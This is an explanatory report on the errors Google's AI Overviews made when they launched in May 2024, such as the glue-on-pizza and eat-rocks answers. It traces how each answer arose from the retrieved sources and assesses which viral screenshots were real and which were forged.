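# The Google AI Overviews launch errors of May 2024

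## What is an AI Overview, and how did it reach American searchers in May 2024?

An AI Overview is a short summary that a language model writes from web pages. Google places it above the other search results, with links to some of those pages. Google began showing these summaries to everyone in the United States in mid-May 2024. Within about ten days, users and reporters had found overviews that advised putting glue on pizza and eating rocks, and by the end of the month Google had published an explanation and a list of fixes. Producing an overview from a search query takes several stages, and an error can enter at any of them.

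A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities learned from a very large body of text. This process does not check whether the sentences are true. When a model makes a statement that neither its sources nor the facts support, engineers call it a hallucination. MIT Technology Review, in *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong*, warned that this risk will remain as long as systems write this way.

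The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents relevant to the question and the model writes its answer from them. Grounding means tying what the model writes to retrieved documents that are supposed to support it. Google's 2026 guide for website owners treats the two terms as names for one technique, but the distinction is useful because retrieved pages may support an answer only in part. A model given ten good pages can still write a sentence that none of them supports.

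### From query to summary

Google's guide contains a harmless example, the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which will do for the whole route.

Google's systems determine whether a query gets an overview, a step known as triggering. According to Google's earlier guide, *AI features and your website*, an overview appears only where the systems determine that it is "additive to classic Search", and often none appears. The lawn query looks like a good candidate. Google tells advertisers that the feature suits queries with no single right answer, according to PPC Land's *Explaining AI Overviews*, and there are many ways to deal with weeds. Google also withholds overviews on what it calls "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that Google does not publish the thresholds or the list of topics.

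Outsiders therefore have to infer the rule from Google's behaviour. Xu and colleagues built a crawler that entered 55,393 trending queries into Google over 40 days in the spring of 2026, each in a fresh browser with no history, and recorded which of them produced an overview. Queries phrased as questions produced one far more often than other queries. Another of Google's stated conditions is "high confidence in the quality of the responses". A system could hardly judge that quality before retrieving at least some pages, so there is probably a later check as well as an initial decision. Google has not confirmed this inference from its wording.

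The system then retrieves information without browsing the live web. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Gary Illyes Interviewed On AI Search, Content & SEO* (2025) reports that Illyes, of Google, told interviewers that AI Overviews draw on the Search index, the stored record of the web that Google's crawlers keep up to date. The system may also search for more than the user typed, which Google calls query fan-out. From the lawn question, the model might generate "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn", and run them all at once. Nikola Todorovic, a Google search director, described the same sequence, according to Search Engine Journal, with separate results for each sub-query combined into one answer.

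The entry requirements for a page are light. It must be in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the few lines of text under a link. The 2026 guide adds that the site must be included in the generative features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. None of these conditions requires the page to be accurate; Google leaves that to its ranking systems. User-generated content, which the public posts on forums, question sites and social media, can meet the conditions just as a university's gardening advice can. *AI Overviews*, Google's post of 30 May 2024 on the launch errors, called forums "a great source of authentic, first-hand information". That view is defensible for lawn care, since someone who has dug out dandelions for ten years may well know more than a shop that sells weedkiller.

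Google has disclosed least about the next step, in which its systems choose passages from the pages they have fetched. It has told site owners that the systems "review the specific information" on retrieved pages and can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. It is unknown how many pages they use or how they weigh a source's trustworthiness against how closely it matches the query. Xu and colleagues studied the choice of sources from outside Google and found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in overviews did not appear among the first-page results for the same query. They interpret this as a sign that overviews draw on a different pool of sources from the ranked results and prioritize them differently. Fan-out could produce a similar figure without a separate ranking, because a page that ranks well for a related search, such as "remove weeds without chemicals", may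 not be on the first page for the original question.

There is similar uncertainty about AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature. PPC Land's *AI Mode* mentions FastSearch, a system known from antitrust filings that returns results faster than full Search but at lower quality. Google has not confirmed that AI Mode relies on it, and it is even less certain whether AI Overviews do.

Then a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, that the company has customised for Search writes the text. Google says in its explainer on the feature that the model works with the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. The company says that it built overviews to show only information that "top web results" back up, and it bases its claim that overviews generally do not hallucinate on this design.

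A link beside a sentence about herbicides may not be the source of that sentence, though readers naturally assume it is. In the earlier of its two guides, Google explains that its models identify further supporting pages "while responses are being generated", and in the explainer it describes finding results "to support the information presented in the overview". A page found this way may agree with the sentence without being its source, or it may not agree. Nelson Liu, a Stanford computer scientist who tested four early search products of this kind, set the minimum standard in Stanford HAI's *Generative search engines* that such products should cite sources and that the citations should support the statements.

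Most of these descriptions date from 2025 and 2026, and the product has changed since its launch. Google's May 2024 description was much less detailed. It described a customised model, integrated with the core ranking systems, that finds good results in the index and shows links to them. Neither of Google's two main posts that month mentions fan-out. The launch version may have used only the results for the query as typed, which would have made it more prone to errors when those results were poor.

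### Three ways to answer the same question

For most of its history, Google would have answered the lawn query with a ranked list of pages, such as a garden centre's product recommendation, a university department's explanation of soil and a forum argument about vinegar. Each site was responsible for its own statements, and Google was responsible only for their order. Xu and colleagues write that Google chose what to show, while users chose what to read and whom to trust.

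A featured snippet, which predates AI Overviews, copies a passage from one web page and shows it as a direct answer, with a link. *LLMs might not be the future of search*, a post on a discussion forum, explains that an overview differs because a generative model writes new text, whereas a snippet quotes. If the snippet on weeds is bad advice, Google has chosen a poor page, but the words are still the garden centre's, and a reader who knows the garden centre can discount them.

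The sentences in an AI Overview are new. They may combine the garden centre, the university and the forum in one evenly toned paragraph that nobody behind those pages wrote or agreed to. To the reader, the speaker appears to be Google. The argument about vinegar, which was visible as an argument in the thread, can become a flat recommendation. Readers can still check the links, but this is now an extra task, whereas with a ranked list they had to open a page to learn much at all. Xu and colleagues add that many people may not realise that a machine wrote the text. The label above it should help, although Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) lists its removal from some overviews among the month's news.

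Axios' *Google's AI summaries cause headaches and spawn memes*, published on 24 May 2024, pointed out that courts might treat a company that writes its own answers as a publisher. The company could then lose the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. In the same article, the writer Rusty Foster objected on behalf of the sites that supply the material, calling the summaries "plagiarism at scale".

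### From opt-in experiment to default

Google had long used AI in Search, starting with a spelling corrector in 2001, according to its *An overview of SGE* (2023). The Search Generative Experience (SGE), announced in May 2023, was the first version to put a written answer on the results page. *Supercharging Search with generative AI* illustrated it with the example of a family with a dog and children under three choosing between Bryce Canyon and Arches national parks. *An overview of SGE* included a chapter headed "Known limitations" next to the one on how the system worked.

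At first, people had to sign up to use SGE. Google's *3 new ways generative AI can help you search* said users in the United States could join a waitlist for Search Labs, the company's programme for early experiments, or tap an icon in the Google app or Chrome. Before the full launch, Google also tested generated answers on some of its ordinary search traffic, so some people saw them without signing up.

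The experimental stage ended on 14 May 2024 at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, announced in *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) that the feature, now called AI Overviews, would begin rolling out to everyone in the United States that day. She expected it to reach hundreds of millions of users within the week and over a billion people by the end of the year. Her post was subtitled "Let Google do the searching for you". On stage, the line was "let Google do the Googling for you". Platformer's *Google's broken link to the web* reported that it was repeated several times during the keynote and interpreted it as a sign that Google had come to regard browsing the web as a chore.

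Most Americans got only the plain summary in May. Reid also promised answers to questions with several conditions, such as a search for a Boston yoga studio with a good introductory offer within walking distance of Beacon Hill, as well as searches by video and a button to simplify an overview's wording. These features were to appear in Search Labs first. She reported, without giving data, that people had used overviews "billions of times" in the trial and were more satisfied with their results, and that links inside an overview drew more clicks than the same pages would have drawn as ordinary listings.

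Users did not have to sign up this time, and avoiding the feature took some effort. Axios reported in May 2024 that they could turn the summaries off, "at least for now". Google now says in its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that overviews are a core feature users cannot turn off, though they can apply a "Web" filter after each search to see only text links. It also warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes". By June 2026 the feature had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by Google's count, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026).

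### What Google tested beforehand

In its post of 30 May 2024, Google said that it had tested the feature extensively before launch through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output, evaluations on samples of typical user queries, and trials on a proportion of live search traffic. The only result it gave was that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. It did not give the accuracy rate, the number of queries or the instructions to the red team, so nobody outside the company can judge how thorough the testing was.

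The methods have a predictable weakness, because a sample of typical queries contains few strange ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the system handles one query in a million badly. A random sample of 100,000 queries would have about a 9.5% chance of including at least one of these (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000). Google receives billions of queries a day, and each billion would include about a thousand. A system can therefore do very well on the sample and still produce bad answers every day after launch. Google made roughly this point in its defence when it wrote that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

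But the trial in Search Labs had already run to billions of uses, and at the same imaginary rate it would have included thousands of such queries, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Someone also has to notice and report a wrong answer, and Google did not disclose how many of the trial's answers anyone had checked. Red-teaming is best suited to finding rare failures, since testers can try odd questions directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. Whether they did so depended on what Google asked them to look for. A team that spent its time on dangerous or offensive requests might never have tried a silly question about food.

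## What did the summaries say, and which screenshots were real?

Most of what the public knows about the launch errors comes from screenshots, which anyone can alter. Many of the answers shared in May 2024 were genuine, and reporters reproduced them. For others, the only evidence is a screenshot on social media. A few of the most popular screenshots were forgeries that news outlets reported as fact.

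### From 19 to 31 May

The wave of posts began on Sunday 19 May, the first weekend after the launch, when a user of X shared an overview that listed things a rattlesnake bite victim should never do as steps to try. The post had 406,000 views by the time Walker (2024), in *Google Search AI Overviews / Gemini AI Overview*, catalogued the episode for Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. A headline from about the next day was about an overview that suggested blinker fluid for cars, a made-up product used to prank new drivers. Morris (2024), in *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, reproduced two posts from 21 May. In one, a user complained that overviews seemed to present satire as fact, and in the other, a user explained how to get more errors by typing "1000km to" followed by a word.

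The glue answer spread widely on 22 May. Someone had searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", and among several sensible tips the overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. One post of the screenshot got more than 106,000 likes in two days. Another, which showed it beside the old Reddit joke it seemed to come from, reached 3.2 million views. On the same day people shared an overview that said a dog had played in the NBA, and another that said thirteen American presidents had degrees from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. By then the posts had become a running joke. Many put an absurd overview above an optimistic remark by Steven Levy, an editor at WIRED, that AI models were still improving and that the results were "not tricks".

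On 23 May Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, posted an overview that described Barack Obama as the only Muslim US president. Two of the best-known suspect images, about a dog in a hot car and gay characters in Star Wars, date from the same day. In its statement to Morris that Thursday, Google called the viral examples "isolated" and blamed very uncommon queries, but did not mention fakes. By Friday it had changed its wording. Business Today's *Google criticised as AI Overview makes errors saying Obama is Muslim* (2024), a reprint of a CNBC report, quoted a spokesperson as saying there were some examples that "were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Google now also promised "swift action" on answers that broke its content policies.

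Clare Duffy of CNN reported that Google was turning off some results within days of the launch. PYMNTS's *Google Scrambles to Fix AI After ‘Glue on Pizza’ Glitch* cited a report in The Verge on Sunday 26 May that viral answers were disappearing. Google published its full account on 30 May. The next day, the Associated Press repeated one of its earlier questions to AI Overviews and got another flawed answer.

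### Answers that reporters got for themselves

The best evidence for an error is a first-hand account from a named person who typed the query and saw what came back. Avram Piltch, an editor, gives one for every example in Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem with training*. He entered the queries between 15 and 25 May, some of them his own and some copied from posts on X. His evidence is also screenshots, but he says who took them, when, and what he typed.

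Piltch searched for "cheese won't stick to pizza", slightly different from the viral query, and got an overview that recommended mixing in glue "to prevent tackiness". In the viral version, the glue was meant to add tackiness. The difference suggests that the system had written a new answer on the same theme. When Piltch asked how many rocks to "eat" each day, he got no overview, but he got one when he changed the verb to "consume". Casey Newton separately confirmed the rock advice in Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, where the recommended amount was one to three a day. The viral version recommended at least one small rock and credited the advice to geologists at UC Berkeley.

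Several people reported getting the Obama answer. Mitchell made the query herself and told the Associated Press that the overview cited a chapter in an academic book, which discussed the false theory without endorsing it. Gizmodo's *Google Search Is Now a Giant Hallucination* also reported an overview that suggested Obama was Muslim. By the time Piltch tried, the original question no longer produced the answer, but replacing "presidents" with "heads of state" did.

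Piltch also reproduced the answer about presidents' degrees. According to the viral version, thirteen presidents had earned 59 degrees at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It listed Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, as a 2005 graduate, and credited Andrew Johnson, who died in 1875, with fourteen degrees from the years 1947 to 2012. Gizmodo traced the answer to a light-hearted 2016 post by the university's alumni association about graduates who shared a president's name. The dates were probably right for those graduates, but the overview had attached them to the presidents.

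The evidence for the gasoline spaghetti answer is a little weaker. Platformer reported it as real, and Gizmodo included a gasoline recipe among the strange overviews it had found, but neither described the search in any detail. The answer is easy to believe, though, because when Piltch asked whether he could use gasoline in a recipe, the overview answered yes and warned only that gasoline is flammable.

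Reporters could also produce new errors with their own searches. When Gizmodo asked whether a dog had ever owned a hotel, the summary said yes, citing a 30-foot statue of a beagle and two hotel owners who had dogs. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* describes an answer saying that dogs had played in the National Football League. In both cases, AI Overviews treated the question's premise as true and then looked for support. Piltch noticed the same pattern in answers to queries that began "health benefits of".

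Google itself has admitted to far fewer errors. In its post of 30 May, it accepted that the rock and glue answers were real and acknowledged, without giving examples, that overviews had misread the language of web pages in "a small number of cases". It had already removed the Obama answer for breaching its policies.

### What the Associated Press found

The Associated Press (AP) asked the system several questions and showed some of the answers to specialists. The Independent's *Cats on the moon?*, which carried the first AP report, takes its title from the strangest answer. When a reporter asked whether cats had been on the moon, the overview read, "Yes, astronauts have met cats on the moon, played with them, and provided care". According to the overview, Neil Armstrong said "one small step for man" because the step was a cat's, and Buzz Aldrin deployed cats on Apollo 11. These claims are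 false. AP did not trace the story to a page, so the system may have repeated somebody's joke as fact or made the story up.

Robert Espinoza, a biologist at California State University, Northridge, and president of the American Society of Ichthyologists and Herpetologists, read the answer to AP's snakebite question and called it "impressively thorough". This result differs from the rattlesnake post of 19 May, but the two are compatible because AP asked about a snakebite in general, the answers change from one run to the next, and Google may have corrected something in between.

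The most instructive answer was about which wild mushrooms to eat. *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* (O'Brien, 2024) describes the overview as long and mostly technically correct. Mary Catherine Aime, a professor of mycology at Purdue University, reviewed it and found that a lot of information was missing, with "the potential to be sickening or even fatal". For example, the overview emphasised looking for solid white flesh in puffballs, which many of their potentially deadly lookalikes also have. Readers without training would not have spotted the gap, and a screenshot of the answer would not have been funny.

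AP asked the question again on 31 May, the day after Google announced its fixes. The answer was different, but Aime still called it "problematic". It now compared chanterelles to seashells or flowers, which she said they do not resemble.

### Answers known only from screenshots

Several of the most alarming examples have no such support. The rattlesnake overview told readers to apply ice or heat, tie a tourniquet, and cut the wound or try to suck out the venom. Axios mentioned it among the errors but did not report running the search. One detail suggests the screenshot is real. Its last step was to "Give the victim anything to eat or drink, especially not alcohol or aspirin", which makes no sense as an instruction but would make sense under the heading "Do not". Most likely, the system copied a list of warnings and left out the heading. Someone could have forged that mistake, but it would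 be unusually subtle for a joke.

The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) described another overview, about cleaning a washing machine. The bold text, which most people would read first, recommended "chlorine bleach and white vinegar" and seemed to suggest mixing them, which can produce poisonous chlorine gas. Smaller type below gave instructions to clean with one and then the other. The Times attributed the example to people who had shared it and did not say that its reporters had reproduced it.

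The Times was equally careful about the claim that 17 presidents had been white, which it attributed to screenshots on X. Platformer repeated the number as fact. The correct figure at the time was 44, every president except Obama.

Business Today also attributed its examples to users' screenshots. In one, the overview cited WebMD for the claim that staring at the sun is generally safe for 5 to 15 minutes, or up to 30 minutes for people with darker skin. Another said that 1919 was 20 years ago. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers* reproduced overviews on the health benefits of running with scissors and of taking a bath with a toaster. Duffy reported that a user had posted an overview saying that no African country begins with K, although Kenya does.

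These probably include some real answers. They look much like the ones that reporters reproduced, and Google did not name any of them as fakes when it listed dangerous topics on which the overviews had never appeared. That omission is weak evidence, since the list gave only a few examples. Piltch tried to reproduce one such claim, an overview on the health benefits of tobacco "for tweens", and could not. But when he asked about the benefits of tobacco alone, the overview listed better sports performance and improved mental health.

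### The fakes

The forgery that caused the most trouble showed an overview answering a search about depression by quoting a Reddit user who suggested jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times included it as a real result in the first version of its article. On 24 May the paper published a correction, citing a Google spokeswoman who called the result a fake that never appeared in real searches. The revised article describes the screenshot as manipulated and says that people were competing to share the most outlandish response.

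A Guardian headline of 24 May, visible in a collection of press coverage that Walker reproduces, said that the tool "reportedly" told users to jump off a bridge. Quartz still presented the bridge answer as a viral case of what AI Overviews had suggested after Google's post of 30 May, even though the same article quoted Google's statement, a few lines later, that the overviews about depression had never appeared.

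The image about a dog in a hot car spread in a similar way. An X user posted it on 23 May, and it gained more than 51,000 likes within a day. The supposed overview said that leaving a dog in a hot car was always safe and cited a Beatles hit on the subject, with lyrics, above a realistic chart of how quickly cars heat up. Walker listed it alongside genuine errors. So did Neowin's *Google's new AI Overviews in Search are already generating major factual errors*, which explained that the apparent source was a fictional Beatles song. Neowin later added Google's statement about "doctored" examples to the top of the article but kept the dog example.

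A week later, Google said in its post that overviews on leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared". It is less certain that the Star Wars image was fake. It presented two invented characters with crude comic names as the first gay couple in the films. Know Your Meme considers it a probable parody, but Google did not mention it. The image had 3.7 million views, more than the genuine glue post that Walker recorded.

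People had some reason to believe these images. The fake answer about a Beatles song on hot cars was no sillier than the real one about Neil Armstrong's cat, which AP got directly from Google. Platformer argued that once Google was recommending that people eat rocks, almost any result shared on social media seemed plausible. People could also mistake a correct answer for an error. Gizmodo asked Google whether a dog had ever flown a plane, expecting nonsense, but got a correct "yes" with good sources.

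The number of fake screenshots is unknown. Google said there were "a very large number" but gave no count or list. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* reported this as "most" of the screenshots shared, which Google had not claimed. Platformer wrote that many of the most viral ones were fake but did not say which.

For the three topics Google named, the public evidence is essentially the company's word. Google is in the best position to know what its system displayed, but it had an obvious interest in the answer. It encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to "do a search themselves to check". By then this was a poor test, because Google had spent a week removing real answers, so a search on 30 May that returned no advice about rocks would not have shown that the rock answer was fake.

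### Which answers could have hurt someone?

Many of the errors, such as those about Andrew Jackson's degree and a dog playing professional hockey, were harmless because nobody would base a decision on them. The glue and rock answers were bad advice about what to eat, but so obviously bad that few people would have followed them. The journalist Katie Notopoulos did eat glue pizza for a story, according to Platformer.

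Answers that sounded reasonable to somebody with an urgent problem were more dangerous. When Piltch asked how to treat appendix pain at home, the overview recommended boiled mint leaves and a high-fibre diet. Lower down, it mentioned taking antibiotics prescribed by a doctor. It omitted the warning that appendicitis needs immediate medical attention, although the first page it cited included it. The mushroom answer posed the same kind of danger, as did the rattlesnake and washing-machine overviews if the screenshots were genuine. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told AP that people who are stressed or in a hurry are more likely to accept the first answer they see.

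None of these reports documents an injury. Margaret Mitchell, a former AI ethics researcher at Google (not Melanie Mitchell), wrote that "clearly foreseeable harms" should be pointed out before, for example, a child died, Axios reported. The lack of known victims is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. Someone who became ill after picking mushrooms might never connect the illness with a search result, and would have trouble proving the connection once the text had changed.

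### Why checks failed, and what screenshots leave out

Repeating a viral search and finding nothing odd did not prove that the screenshot was fake. The systems generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a good answer one minute and a bad one the next. Small changes in wording could also change the result. Piltch got an overview for the pros and cons of "smacking" a child, but not for "spanking".

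Searches at Gizmodo occasionally returned a notice that no AI overview was available. A Google spokesperson explained that the systems sometimes start generating an overview and then withhold it because it falls short of a quality threshold. This explanation is direct evidence for the later check that Google's guide for site owners only implies. It also means that an answer close to the threshold could appear for one user and not for another.

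heise online's *Too much glue on the pizza and gasoline in the spaghetti*, drawing on The Verge, reported that Google was apparently deleting affected results by hand. A writer at Lifehacker tried about two dozen ordinary queries, such as how to make banana pudding, and saw no overviews, even for questions that the feature had answered correctly in earlier searches. Platformer found that the rock answer it had confirmed earlier was gone. Reproducing an error was therefore good evidence that it was real, but a failed attempt could mean that the screenshot was forged, that Google had deleted the answer, or that the answer didn't appear by chance.

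Even if every screenshot were authenticated, the collection could not show how often overviews were wrong, because the same screenshots could result from very different error rates. Suppose, for illustration, that users posted 300 genuine errors while Google displayed 100 million overviews. If users posted every error, the error rate would be three in a million. If they posted only one error in 10,000, there would have been three million errors, a rate of 3%.

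The people collecting these examples were also looking for failures. Some used search formulas such as "1000km to", and Google complained of nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Search Engine Land, which harshly criticized the feature, acknowledged that social media does not give an entirely accurate picture of reality. A Gizmodo reporter found the overviews "more often right than wrong", though each wrong answer made it harder to trust the next.

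This selection makes the feature look worse than it was on ordinary questions, but it also hides errors that aren't funny enough to share. When Piltch asked whether his AMD B550 motherboard would take a Ryzen 7800X3D processor, the overview said it would, although the chip does not fit the socket. An answer like that can cost a buyer several hundred dollars but will never go viral, and most people who receive it will not know it is wrong until the parts arrive. To estimate an error rate, someone has to choose the queries before seeing any answers, then check the dull answers as carefully as the ridiculous ones.

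## How did a forum joke and a satirical article become answers?

The glue, rock and Obama answers have the best-documented sources of all the launch errors. In each case people found a page whose details match the overview, and Google confirmed the match for the rocks answer. How the pages led to the answers is less certain, because Google has not published logs showing which pages its systems fetched for these queries or which passages reached the model. A Google spokesperson would not confirm to MIT Technology Review that AI Overviews use retrieval-augmented generation. Any account of which step failed is therefore inferred from the query, the source and the answer.

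Comparing an answer with its source can help show which step failed. The answer will agree with the source if the system retrieved a bad page and summarised it well, but not if it retrieved a good page and summarised it badly.

### The glue comment

The technology blogger Gruber (2024) quoted in full the tip that made the answer famous. The tip was to mix cheese into the sauce and then add an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue. Gruber pointed out that mixing in the cheese was just as wrong as adding glue, since nobody makes pizza that way. Hardly anyone else noticed the first mistake, presumably because the glue drew their attention.

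The glue suggestion came from a roughly 11-year-old comment in a Reddit thread about how to stop cheese sliding off a slice of pizza. According to Foodie's *PSA — Please Don't Use Glue To Make Cheese Stick To Pizza*, a user had proposed mixing an eighth of a cup of Elmer's, an American brand of school glue, into the sauce. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quoted more of the comment, including the assurance that "any glue will work as long as it's non-toxic". The AI answer is very unlikely to have matched the comment's odd quantity, safety condition and instruction to put the glue in the sauce by coincidence.

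The tip left out the best clues that the advice was a joke: the commenter's username, Fucksmith, and the promise that the glue would "add a little unique flavor". It kept the ingredient, the amount and the purpose because a recipe needs them. Summaries are supposed to drop incidental detail, but in this case that detail showed that the comment wasn't serious.

Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington who specialises in online search, told MIT Technology Review that the post had probably looked relevant and that something then went wrong in retrieval. "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right," he said, and the part of the process that writes the answer "doesn't question that". His explanation fits the evidence, because the thread was about exactly the problem in the query and a system that looks for close matches would be likely to retrieve it.

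The failure most likely came later, when the system chose which passages to use. The web has plenty of good advice about pizza, and Platformer counted the pizza question among the ordinary ones that Google had handled well before AI Overviews. The same overview also contained sensible tips, so better material was evidently available. Forum threads make choosing passages harder because one page has many authors. A thread may deserve its place in the search results for its many good replies and still contain a worthless one. If the system assesses only the page as a whole, it can quote a reply without checking whether that reply is any good.

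The model that wrote the text could also have caught the mistake, since it had presumably learned in training that glue is not food. Later experiments have examined how models weigh the pages they retrieve. The glue answer returned in June 2024, in what The Star's *Glue on pizza?* (2024) described as a "self-fulfilling feedback loop".

### The geologists of Berkeley

The rock answer began with a 2021 article in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. It is written as a short news report, with a Berkeley dateline and a quoted expert, Dr. Joseph Granger. He complains that the American diet is "severely lacking" in sediment and recommends a daily serving of pebbles, geodes or gravel, hidden in peanut butter or ice cream if necessary. The article ends with several overzealous people having gone to hospital after trying to eat boulders.

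Gruber's copy of the overview follows this text closely. It repeats the advice to eat a rock a day, attributes it to Berkeley geologists, and gives their reason, that rocks contain minerals and vitamins important for digestive health. The boulders and the peanut butter are missing, so once again the part that sounded like advice remained without the obvious jokes.

Most retellings omit the overview's second sentence, "However, some say that eating pebbles regularly is not a good idea". The reason given was that pebbles can get stuck in the large intestine. The Onion's article contains no such warning, so the system must have found it on another page or the model must have generated it. The overview set this sound medical objection, attributed only to "some", against its opening advice from fictional geologists at a named university.

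Ben Collins, the new chief executive of The Onion, was among those who recognised the joke, and the story soon became that Google was citing his publication, as in Molloy (2024), *Google's AI-Generated Search Results Keep Citing The Onion*. But the page that Google listed belonged to ResFrac, which makes software for simulating hydraulic fracturing, a way of releasing oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock. Defector's *Google's Got Nothing But Wrong Answers* corrected this, and ResFrac confirmed it. In May 2024, the company added a note to its page, headed "Welcome to our AI visitors!", which explains that observers had noticed ResFrac among the sources of the rock advice. Google's post of 30 May did not name the site but described it as that of "a geological software provider".

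ResFrac reposted the article because The Onion had illustrated it with a photograph of a geophysicist who advised the company, as ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) now explains. The page reproduces The Onion's headline and text and ends with a link to the full article. Apart from that link, the current page identifies The Onion only in the note from May 2024.

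The missing name mattered because The Onion writes in the style of the news it mocks, and readers who see its name know that Dr. Granger is invented. ResFrac's site carried the same words under the name of a technical company that works with rock. Human visitors could still tell from the content that the article was a joke, but a system that relied on the site's reputation would not have flagged it, and might even have counted the company's expertise in the article's favour. Google has not disclosed whether its systems assessed the article this way.

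Copying removed the label in this case, though no one meant to deceive. Gruber described a similar chain of copying behind the recipe for spaghetti cooked with gasoline, which he said Google's model had taken from another AI system. The software developer Craig Hockenberry compared the process to a game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person.

Platformer suggested that Google could "probably get a long way" by removing The Onion from its search engine's news sources. That might have prevented other errors, but the copy of the article on ResFrac's site would have remained in the index.

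In the rock answer, the writing step did roughly what Google had designed it to do. The answer's first sentence has high claim fidelity, meaning that the cited page supports it, but the page was not credible. Retrieval could hardly have done much better, because almost nobody had written seriously about how many rocks to eat (Google calls such a gap a data void). The most plausible failure is therefore in triggering, the decision to show an overview. If a system finds one suitable page and no independent page that agrees with it, that is a reason to withhold the overview and show only ordinary links. Google's systems showed an overview anyway, which suggests that the quality check either did not test for this kind of weakness or failed to detect it.

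### A sound book and a false answer

Melanie Mitchell's screenshot about Obama came from the query "How many Muslim presidents has the US had?" Obama is a Christian, but his opponents had spent years spreading the conspiracy theory that he is secretly a Muslim.

deHahn (2024), in *Google takes down incorrect AI answer that says Obama was first Muslim*, got the same answer for The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, and identified two sources in the overview. One was a Wikipedia page about the religious affiliations of American presidents, which mentions the conspiracy theory. The other was the chapter that Mitchell had seen cited, from a book published by Oxford University Press. The chapter is *Barack Hussein Obama* (2016), by the historian Rebecca Anne Goetz, and the rest of its title is *America's First Muslim President?*, with a question mark.

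Neither source was a joke. Mitchell told the Associated Press, in a report that The Independent carried, that Google's system was "not smart enough" to see that the chapter did not back up the claim that Obama was a Muslim. The rest of the book offers no support either. Balmer (2016), who reviewed it for The Christian Century in *Political religion, sanctified politics*, was struck by how little its contributors agreed about Obama. He lists portrayals of Obama as a mainline Protestant, an avatar of the evangelical left, a "deliberate and reflective" Christian and a heedless secularist, but none as a Muslim.

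So the overview contradicted its own source, which suggests that the error arose in the writing step. The model seems to have turned a question in a title into a statement. That would be a natural mistake for a system that works from the words on a page, because the title contains almost exactly the phrase in the query, and anyone refuting a theory has to repeat it.

Another possibility is that the model never saw the chapter's argument. Academic chapters are often behind a paywall, and a library catalogue's record of this one lists its title, year, volume and page numbers (74 to 90) but doesn't describe its contents. If the system had fetched a page like that, the model would have had the misleading title and no text to correct it. Retrieval would then be partly at fault for supplying too little, although a careful writer with only the title would still not have answered yes.

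Alternatively, the model may have learned the conspiracy theory in training and written the sentence before the system found a page that seemed to match. Google's guide for site owners, published later, describes a search for supporting pages while the model is writing. If the sentence did come first, the chapter would not have caused the error, and the step that failed would be the check that a citation supports its sentence. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, but in all of them the system cited a respectable source for a claim that the source does not support.

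deHahn reported that The National got the correct answer, that the United States had never had a Muslim president, when it entered the same query without the question mark. Answers vary from one run to the next, so a single pair of searches cannot show whether the question mark made the difference or it was chance. The correct answer does show that the system could find this information or already had it.

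### What a filter would have caught

Many people first reacted to the glue and rock answers by saying that Google should keep jokes out of its sources. A good enough filter would have prevented both answers by removing the text they came from. It would have had to judge individual comments to catch the glue joke and recognise an unlabelled copy of a satirical article to catch the rock advice, which is harder than blocking a list of websites.

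The same filter would not have prevented the error about Obama, because the source came from Oxford University Press, which would be near the top of almost any list of trustworthy publishers. A stricter filter would only have made Google's system more likely to rely on it. Mitchell told MIT Technology Review that interpreting a source correctly is a separate problem from finding one that isn't a joke.

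If Google had checked every sentence of every overview against the page it cited and deleted whatever the page did not support, a competent check would have removed the sentence about Obama. It would have kept the advice to eat rocks, because ResFrac's page does recommend eating one a day. It would also have kept the glue tip if the system had compared it with the Reddit thread. Whether a source is credible and whether an overview matches its source need separate tests, because a system can do very well on either one while failing the other.

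### When a link becomes an assertion

AI Overviews did not introduce the rock article to Google's results. *Warning*, a post on the blog One Foot Tsunami, said that standard results "apparently" surfaced the same nonsense, and Defector reported that Google had begun to display ResFrac's link first for questions about eating rocks. Neither account gives details of a test, and traffic from the viral screenshots may have affected the ranking by then. But the reports are plausible, because a search engine tends to put a page at the top if it is the only one on the web that matches the query.

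The Onion article is a perfectly good search result for "how many rocks should I eat." Someone who types that may well be trying to find the article again, and would be annoyed if Google hid it. A link means only that the page matches the query, as this page did.

In an overview, "eating at least one small rock per day is recommended" is a false claim about nutrition, however well the source page matched the search. One Foot Tsunami thought Google looked less "confidently wrong" in its ordinary results, where the source was easier to see. Digital Trends' *Google just broke search* (2024) likewise objected that the overview did not show readers an Onion article and let them judge it.

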